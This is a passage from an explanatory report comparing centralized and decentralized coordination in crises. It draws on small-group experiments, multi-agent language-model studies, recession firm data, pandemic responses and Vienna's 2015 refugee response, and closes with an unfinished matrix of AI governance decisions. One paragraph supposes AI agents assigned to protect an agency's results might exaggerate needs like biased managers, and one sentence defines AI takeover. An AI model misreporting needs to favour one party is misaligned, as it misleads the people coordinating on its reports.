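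One person can easily compare five cards. *The Impact of Certain Communication Nets Upon Organization and Performance* describes this kind of experiment as a model, without the complexities of a large organization, of how people in government and business assemble information, make decisions and issue orders. Later researchers gave groups harder problems, such as arithmetic puzzles. In a 1964 review of these experiments, Marvin Shaw concluded that centralized networks did better on simple tasks and decentralized ones on complex tasks. He explained this partly by the fact that the person at the centre received more messages than anyone could handle. A mayor's office is overloaded in the same way when it receives questions about three crises at once.

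In *Team Network and Performance*, Reagans, Volvovsky and Burt still accept this pattern, but only for problems with a defined set of solutions. They consider the best network unknown when a group first has to think of possible solutions. *Shared language in the team network performance association* reports that scholars disagree about which network is better even for complex and unfamiliar assignments in general.

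### A murder mystery with a false lead

One reason for the disagreement is that a task can be complex in several ways. In Leavitt's problem, all the information was correct from the start. Shore, Bernstein and Jang (2019), in *The Benefits of Network Centralization for Collective Intelligence in Exploration/Exploitation Problems*, recruited 1,620 people for a fictional murder mystery whose early clues pointed to the wrong suspect. Better clues became available only after most groups had probably agreed on that suspect. Participants had fifteen minutes to search for clues, share them and see which suspects their contacts favoured. The researchers randomly assigned them to positions in seven networks.

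More centralized networks did better, even though the problem was complex. People at the edge could see little of one another's answers, so they felt less pressure to agree, and more of them changed their minds when the new clues appeared. The people at the centre could then spot the better answer and spread it. The forty schools in the earlier example benefited similarly from choosing separately and then comparing results.

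The advantage disappeared when the people at the centre influenced those at the edge without learning from them. A mayor's office that sends out hourly bulletins but doesn't read the replies has the same problem. A nurse who notices that the office's first diagnosis of the infection is wrong may have no way to correct it.

So a city can't decide whether to centralize communication from the complexity of the task alone. Centralization seems more useful when people are likely to agree too soon on a wrong answer, and less useful when they need to combine many pieces of knowledge that the centre would be slow to pass on. Shore and colleagues varied who could talk to whom, while every participant still chose their own answer. Their result therefore supports a centre that collects and spreads information, but doesn't show that the centre should decide.

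### Switching structure halfway

According to contingency theory, an organization should change its structure when its circumstances change, but the theory does not address how hard that is. American researchers tested this with a computer simulation of military command, in which teams defend an airspace using vehicles with different abilities.

In *Asymmetric adaptability*, Moon, Hollenbeck and colleagues compared teams that switched between *functional* and *divisional* structures. In a functional structure, each member specializes in one kind of work, so members constantly depend on one another. In a divisional structure, each member has a mixture of resources and can handle most problems in one area without help. Teams that switched from functional to divisional performed better than teams that switched the other way. Differences in coordination explained the gap, probably because members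 who had learned to rely on one another kept doing so after they no longer had to, while members used to working alone found it hard to start working together.

Hollenbeck, Ellis and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for centralization in *Asymmetry in structural adaptation*, a study of 93 four-person teams. Teams had more trouble moving from a decentralized structure to a centralized one than the reverse. Those that centralized late became less adaptable without gaining efficiency, the main benefit of centralization.

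The same effect may occur with rewards. In *Cutthroat cooperation*, Johnson, Hollenbeck and colleagues found that teams adapt less easily when rewards change from competitive to cooperative than the other way around. If a city judges its agencies separately all year and then announces in an emergency that only total harm counts, the agencies may keep competing for a while.

These findings are a problem for emergency planning. Many cities let agencies run themselves in normal times and expect the mayor's office to take over in a crisis. Moving to central control is the harder switch, and these cities make it when they have the least time to adapt. It would be easier to begin an emergency under one commander and hand decisions to the agencies as the situation becomes clearer. Regular exercises under central control might also help by giving the agencies some experience of it.

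The results also suggest a limit to the simulations in which firms did well by splitting up to search and merging later. A simulated firm can merge its departments in one step with no loss of performance. Real teams that spend the first days deciding separately may be slow to work under a common superior afterwards, and the delay could offset some of what they gained from the search.

### Managers who know different things

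Members of the teams above all wanted the same result, but economists have also run experiments in which participants want different results. In *Communication and Behavior in Organizations*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2019) gave participants a problem like the one Alonso and colleagues modelled, in which two divisions have to suit their local conditions and also match each other.

Participants communicated almost as well as the theory predicts, but they made poorer use of what they learned. Their choices suited local conditions less well than predicted when the divisions decided for themselves, and matched each other less well than predicted when a central manager decided. Each structure was weaker than expected at what it is supposed to do best. These errors went away when the researchers removed the uncertainty about local conditions. Since the two structures' payoffs are close in the model,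 such mistakes could easily determine which one works better.

A centre can also help without making decisions. Brandts and Cooper (2007), in *It's What You Say, Not What You Pay*, studied groups of employees whose pay depended on the lowest effort anyone made. If one person did little, the others' work was wasted, so groups slid into making hardly any effort. A manager could then raise the bonus for working hard together or talk to the employees, and talking worked better. The most effective managers asked for a specific high level of effort and explained that everyone would gain from it. Talking suits agencies that would all prefer the same outcome and mainly doubt whether the others will do their part. It would help less if two agencies wanted the same generator.

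### One AI agent or several?

In these experiments, an AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can often use tools such as web search. Agents are convenient subjects because a researcher can run the same team hundreds of times with one rule changed.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) is the largest of these comparisons. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six *benchmarks*, or standard sets of test tasks. It compared four kinds of team against a single agent as the baseline. Members of an independent team work alone, and a program joins their answers without comparing them. In a decentralized team, all the members debate in rounds. In a centralized team, one agent, the orchestrator, hands out the work and checks the results. A hybrid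 team has an orchestrator and also lets members talk to one another. The single agent and all four kinds of team had the same tools, instructions and total budget for reasoning.

The table gives the single agent's success rate on five of the benchmarks and each team's percentage change from it.

| Task | Single agent succeeds | Independent team | Decentralized team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
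| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Planning in a game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

On the sixth, which consists of tasks at a computer's command line, independent teams gained 1.7% and centralized teams lost 19.2%.

The financial tasks divide easily because one agent can read a company's filings while another reads the news and a third looks at the company's operations. The planning tasks come from the game Minecraft, where an agent has to craft an item from the right materials. A single agent could look up a recipe, lay out the stone and craft a wall in three turns. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was necessary.

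The 80.8% gain is weak evidence for centralization because it is measured against one agent working alone, and a decentralized team gained almost as much. Even agents that never communicated gained 57%, so most of the benefit came from dividing the work. In planning, the independent teams had the 70% loss. Centralized teams lost about 50% and did worse than decentralized teams.

Across all six benchmarks, decentralized teams succeeded 47.7% of the time, single agents 46.6%, and centralized teams 46.3%. Independent teams, whose agents did not communicate, succeeded 37.0% of the time. Communication therefore made several times as much difference as having one agent in charge. Alonso and colleagues' model of two biased managers led to much the same conclusion.

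The fixed budget explains part of the teams' trouble. A single agent took about 7 turns per task and a centralized team almost 28. The budget averaged 4,800 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) per task, which left about 670 tokens a turn for the single agent and 170 for the team. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, so doubling a team from three to six would almost triple the turns. Real agencies bring their own staff and budgets, so adding one to a response doesn't reduce what the others have in this way, though they still have to spend staff time on meetings.

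Teams of agents rarely outperformed a single agent that could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This was the study's most robust statistical result, but there was an exception. On office tasks, decentralized teams did slightly better than single agents, which already solved 63%. The best models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models can do much more alone, so if the threshold still holds, teams are now worth using for fewer of these tasks.

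Kim and colleagues also mixed stronger and weaker models on one kind of task, web research. For all three companies' models, centralized teams did better with strong workers under a weak orchestrator than with weak workers under a strong one.

### Do errors spread more without a centre?

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralized teams by 7.8 and centralized teams by 4.4. They attribute the difference to the orchestrator, which can catch mistakes before they reach the final answer.

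These numbers are estimates, based on records of the agents' work, of how much extra work their failures to coordinate caused. They don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents failed 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. The same ratio for centralized teams compared with single agents is almost exactly 1.

Kim and colleagues used regression to explain why some configurations succeeded more often. Error amplification had no significant effect of its own (*p* = 0.66), though it seemed to do more harm on tasks that single agents were already good at. The study's abstract lists error amplification among its main patterns, but in the regression other features, such as how many turns a team needed for each success, explained more of the differences in performance.

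The regression also isn't strong evidence that errors don't matter. Kim and colleagues gave each structure one value of error amplification and used it for every benchmark. With only five values, a regression can hardly separate error amplification from other differences between the structures. A better test would measure how errors spread in each run and check whether runs where they spread more failed more often.

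The overall model identified the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations when it had been fitted to others from the same benchmark. It was poor at predicting success rates on new kinds of task, which is the situation a city faces in a new kind of crisis. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so their individual results could be off by about 20 percentage points.

### Between the two extremes

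In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 13 settings between full centralization and full decentralization. In the fully centralized system, a controller plans, assigns and reviews the work of five agents. In the fully decentralized system, whichever agent has the problem decides whether to solve it, split it or pass it on. In each of the 13 settings, a coordinator splits the problem into pieces, sends each piece at random to one of these two systems, and combines the results. The settings differ in how large the pieces are and how many go to each system.

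All the agents ran on the same model and kept some memory of earlier problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last column is the chance that a piece went to the decentralized system in the best mixed setting.

| Problems | Fully central | Fully decentralized | Best mixed setting | Chance of going to the decentralized system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 21.7 | 95.3 | 88.7 | Almost 100% |
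| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 61.9 | 48.1 | 66.7 | 20% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro), after practice on puzzles | 66.2 | 84.1 | 85.6 | 100% |
| The same, after practice on exam questions | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 50% or almost 0% (tie) |
| Graduate-level questions (RBench-T) | 55.8 | 55.4 | 73.0 | Almost 0% |
| A further reasoning set (SMFR) | 24.3 | 4.2 | 41.1 | Almost 0% |

A mixed setting beat both extremes in five of the six cases. In three of those five, however, the best setting sent all or almost none of the pieces to the decentralized system (last column), so there was hardly any mixing, which complicates the case for compromise. Those three differed from the extremes in that a coordinator had divided the problem beforehand. On the graduate-level questions, for example, the centralized system got 56% right when it received whole questions and 73% when it received pieces. Peng and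 colleagues caution that their results don't show that mixing caused the gains.

Some of the advantage may also be luck, because with 13 mixed settings and only two extremes, a mixed setting was more likely to score highest by chance. For the exam questions after practice on puzzles, the winning margin was 1.5 percentage points, less than the difference between repeated runs of the same setting. The margins in the last two rows are much larger and harder to explain by luck.

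The decentralized system solved 95% of the puzzles in the first row and the centralized one solved 22%, but the centralized system was ahead by 14 points in competition mathematics, so applying a single rule to every task can fail badly. Results were also more consistent from run to run when the coordinator divided the work into smaller pieces, perhaps because an agent with a narrow job has fewer decisions to make. A mayor may likewise get more consistent results by asking an agency to clear three particular streets than by asking it to "deal with the east side."

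### A manager who can send work back

Most of these comparisons change many things at once, but *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) changed only the manager's authority. Its teams had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager, all AI agents, and wrote business reports about laptops from product details and customer reviews. The manager of a hierarchical team could reject a colleague's work and require a revision, up to twice per report, while the manager of a flat team could only comment. Each kind of team wrote one report on each of 43 laptops, with the same models in the same roles.

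The manager's authority made the reports slightly worse. A panel of five AI judges rated the flat teams' reports 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness and the hierarchical teams' 4.62. They also found the flat teams' writing clearer, although that result depended on which judges were on the panel. Hierarchical teams used 51.5% more tokens. Both kinds of team got nearly all of the laptops' specifications right, so the manager had almost none to correct.

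The hierarchical teams' problems started when they revised their reports. Their first drafts did not differ from the flat teams' reports in length, vocabulary or the researchers' other measures of the text. When the manager demanded changes, the writer typically kept 88% of the draft and added words such as "may" and "could". The final reports were not longer than the flat teams' reports but had 53% more of these words. The researchers found no harm in the 11 cases where the manager never used the authority to demand changes.

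The drop in quality is about a tenth of a point, as scored by AI judges, which may penalize hedging more than people do. Some of the added caution may have been justified. Two people compared 20 pairs of reports without knowing which team had written them, and preferred the flat team's in 21 of the 39 choices that weren't ties, which is too close to an even split to confirm the AI judges' scores. The extra cost and the change in wording are safer findings because they don't depend on anyone's taste.

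Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *OrgAgent*. They arranged agents like a company, with executives who plan, workers who draft and review, and a final layer that controls the answer. This hierarchy beat a flat team in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, and used 46% to 79% fewer tokens in all nine. With one model, the score on a reading test rose from 31 to 63. The two losses were on a test of reasoning about long stories.

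The two studies use "flat" to mean different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Agachan and colleagues' flat team worked in a fixed order, and nobody could send anything back. That short process already worked, and the hierarchy added revisions to it. Wang and colleagues' flat team put seven agents with different jobs into one shared discussion, which became crowded, and the hierarchy replaced it. Their hierarchy could also leave some agents out when a question seemed easy, which saves tokens whether or not anyone has authority.

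The tasks also differ in how easily a reviewer can check the work. The reading tests have short correct answers, and some questions have no answer, so a reviewer can often tell when a draft goes beyond the text. A manager can't check in the same way whether a business report is insightful. Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority to demand revisions helps when the manager can verify the work and does harm when the manager can only offer an opinion. Their experiment didn't vary whether the manager could verify the work, so this remains a hypothesis, but it fits both sets of results. If it is right, the mayor's office should send back an evacuation plan that uses a flooded road but be cautious about sending one back for being unconvincing.

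*Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) varied which agent was formally accountable for a result. This made a difference only when the work passed through that agent, and the best choice depended on the model family. The study also tested several ways of combining agents' work, and none beat the best single model on quality. These results are suggestive at most, because there were only ten problems for each combination.

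### Do the results fit Thompson's scale?

None of these experiments was designed to test Thompson's matching of interdependence to coordination, but some of the tasks resemble his categories closely enough for a rough comparison.

Financial analysis is close to pooled interdependence, since each agent can study its own part of a company. Thompson's matching implies that such agents need little contact, which fits fairly well with the finding that agents with no contact got about 70% of the gain that a centralized team did.

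The Minecraft tasks are sequential, so Thompson would have expected planning to work. But centralized teams, which had a planner, did worse than decentralized teams, and every kind of team did much worse than one agent. Thompson took the division of labour as given and asked how to coordinate it, but these short sequences of steps were better left undivided. The same may be true when a city splits one small job, such as moving the patients of a single ward, among three agencies.

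Leavitt's problem is harder to classify. The students had to pass information in both directions, so their interdependence seems reciprocal, which would call for mutual adjustment. Yet the wheel did best, because one person could easily combine the information and nothing changed while they worked. Shaw's finding about complex tasks is closer to what Thompson expected. Like Argote's study of emergency units, these two results suggest that two-way interdependence may not need mutual adjustment when the work is simple and predictable.

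### From the laboratory to a crisis

Random assignment and matched comparisons make it easier to tell what caused a result, but the experiments leave out several things that matter in a crisis.

The AI agents on each team shared one goal, and none had a budget to protect or anything to gain by exaggerating its needs. The agent experiments therefore test how structure affects communication and workload, but not the bias toward one's own unit that is central to the economic models. If the flood agency and the health department each had an AI agent instructed to protect that organization's results, the two agents might behave more like Alonso and colleagues' biased managers.

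The groups were also small, usually with fewer than ten members. A person at the centre of a wheel network can read notes from four others, but reading notes from forty would be much harder, and a debate among forty agents would be harder still. So whichever structure did better with five members could do worse in a larger group.

The experiments were also short. Leavitt's students spent about fifty minutes on their fifteen rounds, and participants in the murder mystery had fifteen minutes. In a response that lasts weeks, people in a circle might have time to organize themselves, but the person at the centre of a wheel would also have time to become exhausted. Wrong answers had few consequences for the participants, so these experiments don't show how people share information when they are frightened or expect blame.

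Each group in these experiments worked on one problem at a time, and failing at it didn't make any other problem worse, which is the most important gap in the evidence for simultaneous crises. A closer test would give three teams a problem each, make them share equipment, and let one team's failure damage what the others were working on. Researchers could then vary how strongly the three problems affect one another and see at what point a common decision maker begins to help. Using AI agents would make the experiment cheap to repeat, and nobody would get hurt when a team failed.

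## How have centralized and decentralized organizations fared in real crises?

Real crises involve the fear, blame and lasting harm that experiments leave out, but it is much harder to tell what caused a result. Organizations choose their own structures, and a central office is most likely to take over when a crisis is already severe, so a bad outcome may have little to do with the structure.

### Do organizations centralize under threat?

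In 1981, Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed that threats make organizations rigid. According to their *threat-rigidity* thesis, control moves to fewer people, those people take in less information, and the organization falls back on what it already knows how to do. This response may work in a familiar emergency, but *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) points out that it can do harm in a crisis that is new or unusually large.

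Tighter control works badly when the people in charge have less information. If the port city's mayor takes over from the health department, the mayor's office needs to hear more from the clinics than it did before.

The evidence for the threat-rigidity thesis is less settled than its popularity suggests. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than four decades of research and found that many studies had strayed from the thesis's assumptions and core arguments. Researchers still need to establish which threats make organizations rigid, and under what conditions. Training may reduce this rigidity. *Reexamining threat rigidity* recommends the principles of high-reliability organizations and crew resource management, which teaches flight crews to speak up and to use what everyone on board knows.

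Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin questioned whether governments always centralize in a crisis. In a 1993 article, reprinted in Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008), they found centralization, but they also found decisions moving informally to people lower down, leaders leaving problems undecided, and leaders paralysed. Comparing structures by reading emergency plans can therefore mislead, because the plans may not show who actually decides. A city's mayor may be in charge on paper while a pump crew makes the decisions and a health department waits for an answer.

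Governments also centralize between crises. *The politics of crisis management in the Netherlands* (Boin, Kuipers and Wolbers, 2024) describes a "centralization reflex", the belief that crises are managed better when power is concentrated at the top. In 2000, a fireworks explosion in Enschede killed 23 people and overwhelmed the local emergency services. A few months later, a fire in a crowded bar in Volendam killed 14 teenagers. The national government responded by moving fire and emergency health services from the municipalities to 25 safety regions. Since 2010, the mayor of a region's largest city has directed the response to a crisis there. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and two political murders in the Netherlands, the government also created a national coordinator for counterterrorism, whose job soon expanded to other kinds of emergency.

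The safety regions let small towns pool their resources, so they may well have been a sensible reform. But Boin and colleagues also found that Dutch newspapers had used the word "crisis" in connection with policy more often since 2006, although the number of major crisis events hadn't risen noticeably. They worry that leaders who gain power in a crisis have a reason to call ordinary problems crises, or to let them get worse. They present this as an interpretation, since nobody can directly measure how many people feel there is a crisis. If they are right, some of the "crises" that a national government manages were never emergencies, which would make its record look better than it is.

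### Companies in the Great Recession

In June 2009, the Economist Intelligence Unit advised companies to survive the recession by giving power to the people closest to their customers, but in December it advised them to centralize. *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2021) quotes both pieces of advice and tests which was right.

The chemical company DuPont had the same argument during the depression of 1920–21. One senior manager wanted a "dictator" with full authority to deal with the crisis, while another thought the company would adapt better if each product division ran itself. The executives debated for months, and by 1921 DuPont was losing heavily on everything except explosives. That September they gave the divisions authority over their own operations, and the company recovered. The economy was also recovering, so DuPont's history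 alone can't show how much the new structure helped.

Aghion and colleagues use a simple model to show why either side could be right. A plant manager knows more than headquarters but may prefer an action that is bad for the firm. Headquarters can pay to look at early results and overrule the manager if they reveal a bad choice. The gain from centralizing is then

*P*(1 − *α*)*k* − *C*.

Here *k* is the firm's loss when the manager makes the wrong choice, *α* is the chance that the manager's preferred action is also best for the firm, *P* is the chance that headquarters can recognize a wrong choice from the early results, and *C* is the cost of looking at those results.

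Suppose *k* is 100, *α* is 0.5, *P* is 0.8 and *C* is 15. Centralizing is then worth 25. A recession may double *k* to 200, because a manager who won't close a failing product line now does more damage. But it may also make results harder to interpret, since either the manager or the economy could be causing sales to fall. If *P* falls to 0.4, the two changes cancel out and centralizing is still worth 25. If *P* falls to 0.1, centralizing loses 5.

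To find out which effect was larger, Aghion and colleagues used two surveys of manufacturers. For the first, in 2006, interviewers telephoned plant managers at medium-sized firms in ten countries, including France, Germany, Japan and the United States. They asked how much a manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. The managers didn't know that the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers didn't know how well each firm was doing. The second survey, by the US Census Bureau, provided data on 8,800 American plants.

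The researchers then measured how hard the recession had hit each firm, using the change in exports between 2006–07 and 2008–09 for the firm's industry and country, or for the products each American plant made. They didn't use a firm's own sales, because those also depend on how well the firm is run. The table shows the average change in sales per year.

| Firms or plants | Centralized | Decentralized |
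|---|---|---|
| Ten countries, exports did not fall | −2.8% | −3.5% |
| Ten countries, exports fell | −11.0% | −8.2% |
| US plants, exports did not fall | −5.8% | −6.3% |
| US plants, exports fell | −11.1% | −8.0% |

These figures come from the data behind the study's main chart. The study's text gives a larger drop, 11.8%, for centralized firms in the second row. Decentralized firms lost about three percentage points less per year than centralized ones where exports fell, but did no better where exports didn't fall.

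A regression on the ten-country data gives a sense of how the advantage changes with the size of the shock. If *x* is the percentage change in exports, a firm that delegates one standard deviation more than average has yearly sales growth that is higher by

0.36 − 0.042*x* percentage points.

When exports fall by 20%, the advantage is 1.2 points a year. When exports don't change, it is 0.36 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero in this sample. The advantage disappears when exports grow between 8% and 9%. Among the American plants, it increases about half as much for each percentage point of lost exports.

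The results were similar when Aghion and colleagues measured the shock by how long an industry's products last. People can put off buying a new car more easily than food, so makers of durable goods suffer more in a recession. Firms that had delegated more also kept up their productivity better, which counts against the idea that headquarters is needed to force through efficiencies. The effect on profits was in the same direction, but it was statistically significant only among the American plants.

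### Was turbulence the reason?

If delegation helps because local managers understand a changing market better, it should help most where markets changed most. Aghion and colleagues measured market change by *product churn*, the number of products a plant adds or drops divided by the average number it makes. A plant with four products that drops one and adds another has a churn of 2/4, or 0.5. Decentralized plants had an advantage in industries where churn increased more and in industries where share prices became more volatile.

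When the researchers added churn to the regression, the estimated link between export losses and the advantage of delegation shrank by about a quarter and was no longer statistically significant. When they added share-price volatility, the link shrank by about a third in the ten-country data. Turbulence therefore seems to explain part of the advantage, but most of the original estimate remains, though it is now imprecise.

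Most of the benefit came from delegating decisions about sales and new products, while delegating hiring and investment mattered less. This also supports the turbulence explanation, because local knowledge of what customers want is more useful for choosing a product than for deciding how many people to hire.

The firms' later choices don't fit the threat-rigidity thesis well. Those that suffered larger shocks were more likely to delegate afterwards, although follow-up data covered only some of the firms in the ten-country survey. Reorganization was slow in both surveys, which strengthens the study because most firms went through the recession with a structure they had chosen for other reasons.

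### What the company evidence leaves open

Firms that delegate may differ from other firms in ways that help them survive a recession. Aghion and colleagues accounted for many such differences, including management quality, size, and the share of employees with college degrees, and the result held. It also held among plants belonging to the same firm, so a better chief executive or a healthier balance sheet can't be the whole explanation. Before the recession, decentralized firms had not been growing faster than centralized firms in the same industries.

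These checks can't rule out every other explanation. Headquarters may give more freedom to plants whose managers it trusts in an emergency, and that trust may rest on things no survey measures. The researchers had no event that had changed some firms' structures at random. The American survey also asked managers in 2010 to describe their plants in 2005, so some may have misremembered, or described the past in light of how the recession went. Plants that closed before 2009 have no sales growth to measure, so the figures describe only plants that survived.

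The advantage of decentralization was also temporary, appearing in 2008 and disappearing after roughly five years. In the American data, centralized plants in the worst-hit industries were recovering faster than decentralized ones by 2012.

There are stronger reasons to be cautious about applying the result to a flood or an epidemic. Two plants may share an owner and little else, so one manager's mistake needn't affect the other plant. Aghion and colleagues tested whether the need for coordination changed their result, using features such as a firm's size, whether it had several plants, and how many industries it worked in. Only one of the 17 tests was significant at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce. But the number of plants is a poor measure of whether a mistake at one can shut down another.

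A firm's failure can even help its competitors. If a slow centralized firm loses customers to a decentralized one, the decentralized firm's sales hold up, but the economy may be no better off. A district that responds slowly to an infection, however, sends cases to its neighbours. Suppose closing the markets does a district 10 units of harm, but prevents 8 units at home and 6 next door. Two districts that each consider only their own interests will keep their markets open, although each would be 4 units better off if both closed them. The recession data do not show whether delegation works under those conditions.

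The survey also compares firms that delegate more with firms that delegate less, but all of them had a headquarters that could replace a manager or move money between plants. The firms that delegate more are therefore closest to a port city whose mayor lets the agencies choose their responses but keeps control of the emergency budget, not to one where nobody is in charge.

### Comparing governments in the pandemic

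Aghion and colleagues also estimate that differences in delegation account for an average of 15% of the gap in growth between the United States and the other nine countries after the financial crisis. But the figure is over 90% for France and Japan and almost zero for Britain. Sweden doesn't fit this explanation, since its firms delegated more than American firms but its economy grew more slowly. An average of such different results is hard to trust, and comparisons of countries' COVID-19 responses have the same problem.

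Countries differed in the age of their populations, their travel links, and the date the virus arrived. They are also hard to classify as centralized or decentralized. The Dutch response was national, but according to Boin and colleagues, the crisis managers of the safety regions had a dominant role in carrying it out. Researchers could therefore count the Netherlands as centralized because of its national policy or decentralized because of who applied it. Mintzberg's idea of selective decentralization helps here because researchers who use it must specify which decisions they are comparing.

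Central governments tend to take over the worst outbreaks, which can also make the effect of central control appear to be the opposite of what it is. In a hypothetical example, 50 regions have mild outbreaks and 50 have severe ones, and central control prevents a fifth of the deaths wherever the government uses it.

| Outbreak | Regions under central control | Deaths in each | Regions under local control | Deaths in each |
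|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 | 8 | 40 | 10 |
| Grave | 40 | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| Average | | 66 | | 28 |

Central control saves lives in every region that has it, but the average death toll in those regions is more than twice as high as in the others. A researcher who knew how severe each outbreak was before central control began could compare regions with similar outbreaks. In a real epidemic, however, early testing is incomplete, and the government may know things about a region that are never recorded.

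Timing can produce the opposite error. If a government takes control when cases peak, cases may fall afterwards whatever it does, and observers will credit the takeover for the decline.

A credible comparison would therefore need places whose outbreaks were developing in the same way until authority moved in some of them for a reason unrelated to the severity of their outbreaks, such as a court ruling that returned powers to some regions but not others. Even then, infections cross borders. If central control reduces infections in one town, the neighboring town will also have fewer, and the comparison will understate the benefit. The stronger these spillovers are, the more researchers have to compare whole clusters of towns that have little contact with other clusters, which leaves fewer units to compare. Good evidence is therefore hardest to get for crises with strong spillovers, where a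 central decision might matter most.

Public approval isn't a good substitute for such a comparison. Prime Minister Mark Rutte had extremely high ratings after the first wave of COVID-19 in the Netherlands. As more waves followed and critics attacked parts of the response, trust in national politicians almost disappeared. The 1953 floods and the pandemic, which Boin and colleagues consider the country's two largest disasters since the Second World War, both united people behind their leaders at first. High ratings early in a crisis may therefore reflect solidarity more than the quality of the decisions.

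### Vienna without a commander

Between September and December 2015, about 300,000 refugees arrived in Vienna, most of them fleeing Syria, Iraq and Afghanistan. They needed food, medical care, somewhere to sleep, and usually a train onward to Germany or Sweden. In *The Logic of Tact*, Kornberger, Leixnering and Meyer (2019) studied how nine organizations managed this with no central authority over them.

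Eight of the nine organizations were the city administration, its social services agency and medical rescue service, the police, the army, the national railway and two established charities. The ninth, Train of Hope, was a group of volunteers that hadn't existed before the crisis. Within days it was running operations at the main railway station, while the charity Caritas ran them at the other large station. A committee led by the medical rescue service met at the town hall. The city's refugee coordinator couldn't give orders to the army or the railway.

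Nobody had designed this arrangement. The federal government would normally have coordinated the response, but it stayed passive, and organizations acted without clear authority. When the researchers asked who had put Caritas in charge of the station, one of its leaders said the mandate came after the work had started. This case combines two of the patterns that 't Hart and his colleagues described, with no decision at the top and informal decentralization below.

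The tasks were closely linked. When the last train left in the evening, people who had missed it needed beds, but many refused to leave the platforms because they feared the buses would take them to a detention centre. The railway's timetable therefore affected the shelters, and the translators' success affected the railway. The number of arrivals was also unpredictable. On 31 August, officials expected three trains with several hundred refugees, but eight arrived with 8,000.

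Kornberger and colleagues argue that the leaders had too little information to calculate the best action and couldn't follow established roles because they were working outside their usual ones. They relied instead on what the researchers call *tact*, a term they take from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. It means switching quickly between acting and thinking, guided by a feel for the situation and for the other organizations. Leaders had to be at the stations to do this. One official began every day by visiting both, and said sitting in an office had become pointless.

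In Vienna, organizations that barely knew one another coordinated by mutual adjustment. Kornberger and colleagues contrast this with the evacuation of lower Manhattan by boat after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which also had no central coordinator. A tugboat operator in Manhattan could guess what a waterfront worker would do next because each understood the other's trade. In Vienna, the police found Train of Hope "elusive", and Train of Hope suspected the established charities of using the crisis for publicity. The leaders had to keep meeting because they couldn't predict one another's actions from a distance.

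The researchers report that the response worked. Everyone had shelter at night and basic care, onward transport ran smoothly, and the city carried on without major interruptions. There was hierarchy too, because the army and police kept their own chains of command, and the researchers credit hierarchy with giving the response direction.

The case shows that a large response can succeed without a single commander, but not that a commander would have done worse. Kornberger and colleagues chose Vienna partly because its response had been so effective, and they have no similar city with a central command to compare it with. Their evidence comes mainly from interviews with 22 people who led the response and had reason to remember it favourably. They did not interview refugees. The realistic alternative may also have been a federal government that did nothing, which local organizations could easily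 outperform.

People arriving in Vienna could also travel on to Germany. The city's 73 emergency shelters recorded more than 1.3 million overnight stays in four months, or about 11,000 people a night and a little over four nights for each arrival. At the height of the crisis, more than 6,000 people a day were crossing into Austria from Hungary. If Germany had closed its border and everyone had stayed in Vienna, the number needing beds would have doubled in about two days. The charities and the city would have been competing for the same buildings, and someone would have had to decide who got them.

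## Are AI-driven challenges tightly coupled, and how can one tell?

In Vienna, officials could see within a day that the railway's timetable affected the shelters. The problems that rapid AI progress may cause are harder to connect, because some have barely begun. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, call them "grand challenges", and five are useful for testing for tight coupling. Destructive technologies include engineered viruses and, in this test, tools for breaking into computers. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control that people can't take back. Concentration of power means that a few people use AI to dominate everyone else. Epistemic disruption is damage to people's ability to find out what is true. The challenge of digital minds is how to treat AI systems that may deserve moral consideration.

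According to the abstract of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI that speeds up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions coming in rapid succession. If that is right, several challenges may arrive together, but their timing alone wouldn't be evidence that they are tightly coupled. An outbreak in one district and a blackout in another can happen at the same time without affecting each other.

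### Which decisions depend on one another?

Engineers who design complicated products use a *design structure matrix* to find out which decisions they have to make together. Donald Steward described the method in 1981. The matrix lists the same decisions down the side and across the top. An × means the best choice for the decision in that row depends on the choice made for the decision in that column.

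To use the method here, one has to replace broad worries with decisions that somebody could make. For example, "concentration of power" could be replaced with the decision about who may order a company to withdraw a model.

| Decision | Defence | Agents | Protection | Release | Withdrawal | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defence:** how to secure hospital computers and screen orders for synthetic DNA | – | | | | | |
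| **Agents:** how much AI systems may do without a person's approval | | – | × | | | |
| **Protection:** what legal protection AI systems get | | × | – | | | |
| **Release:** who gets a powerful new model, and when | × | × | | – | × | |
| **Withdrawal:** who may order a model off the market, and who reviews the order | | | | × | – | |
| **Labels:** how to mark text and images that AI produced | | | | | | – |

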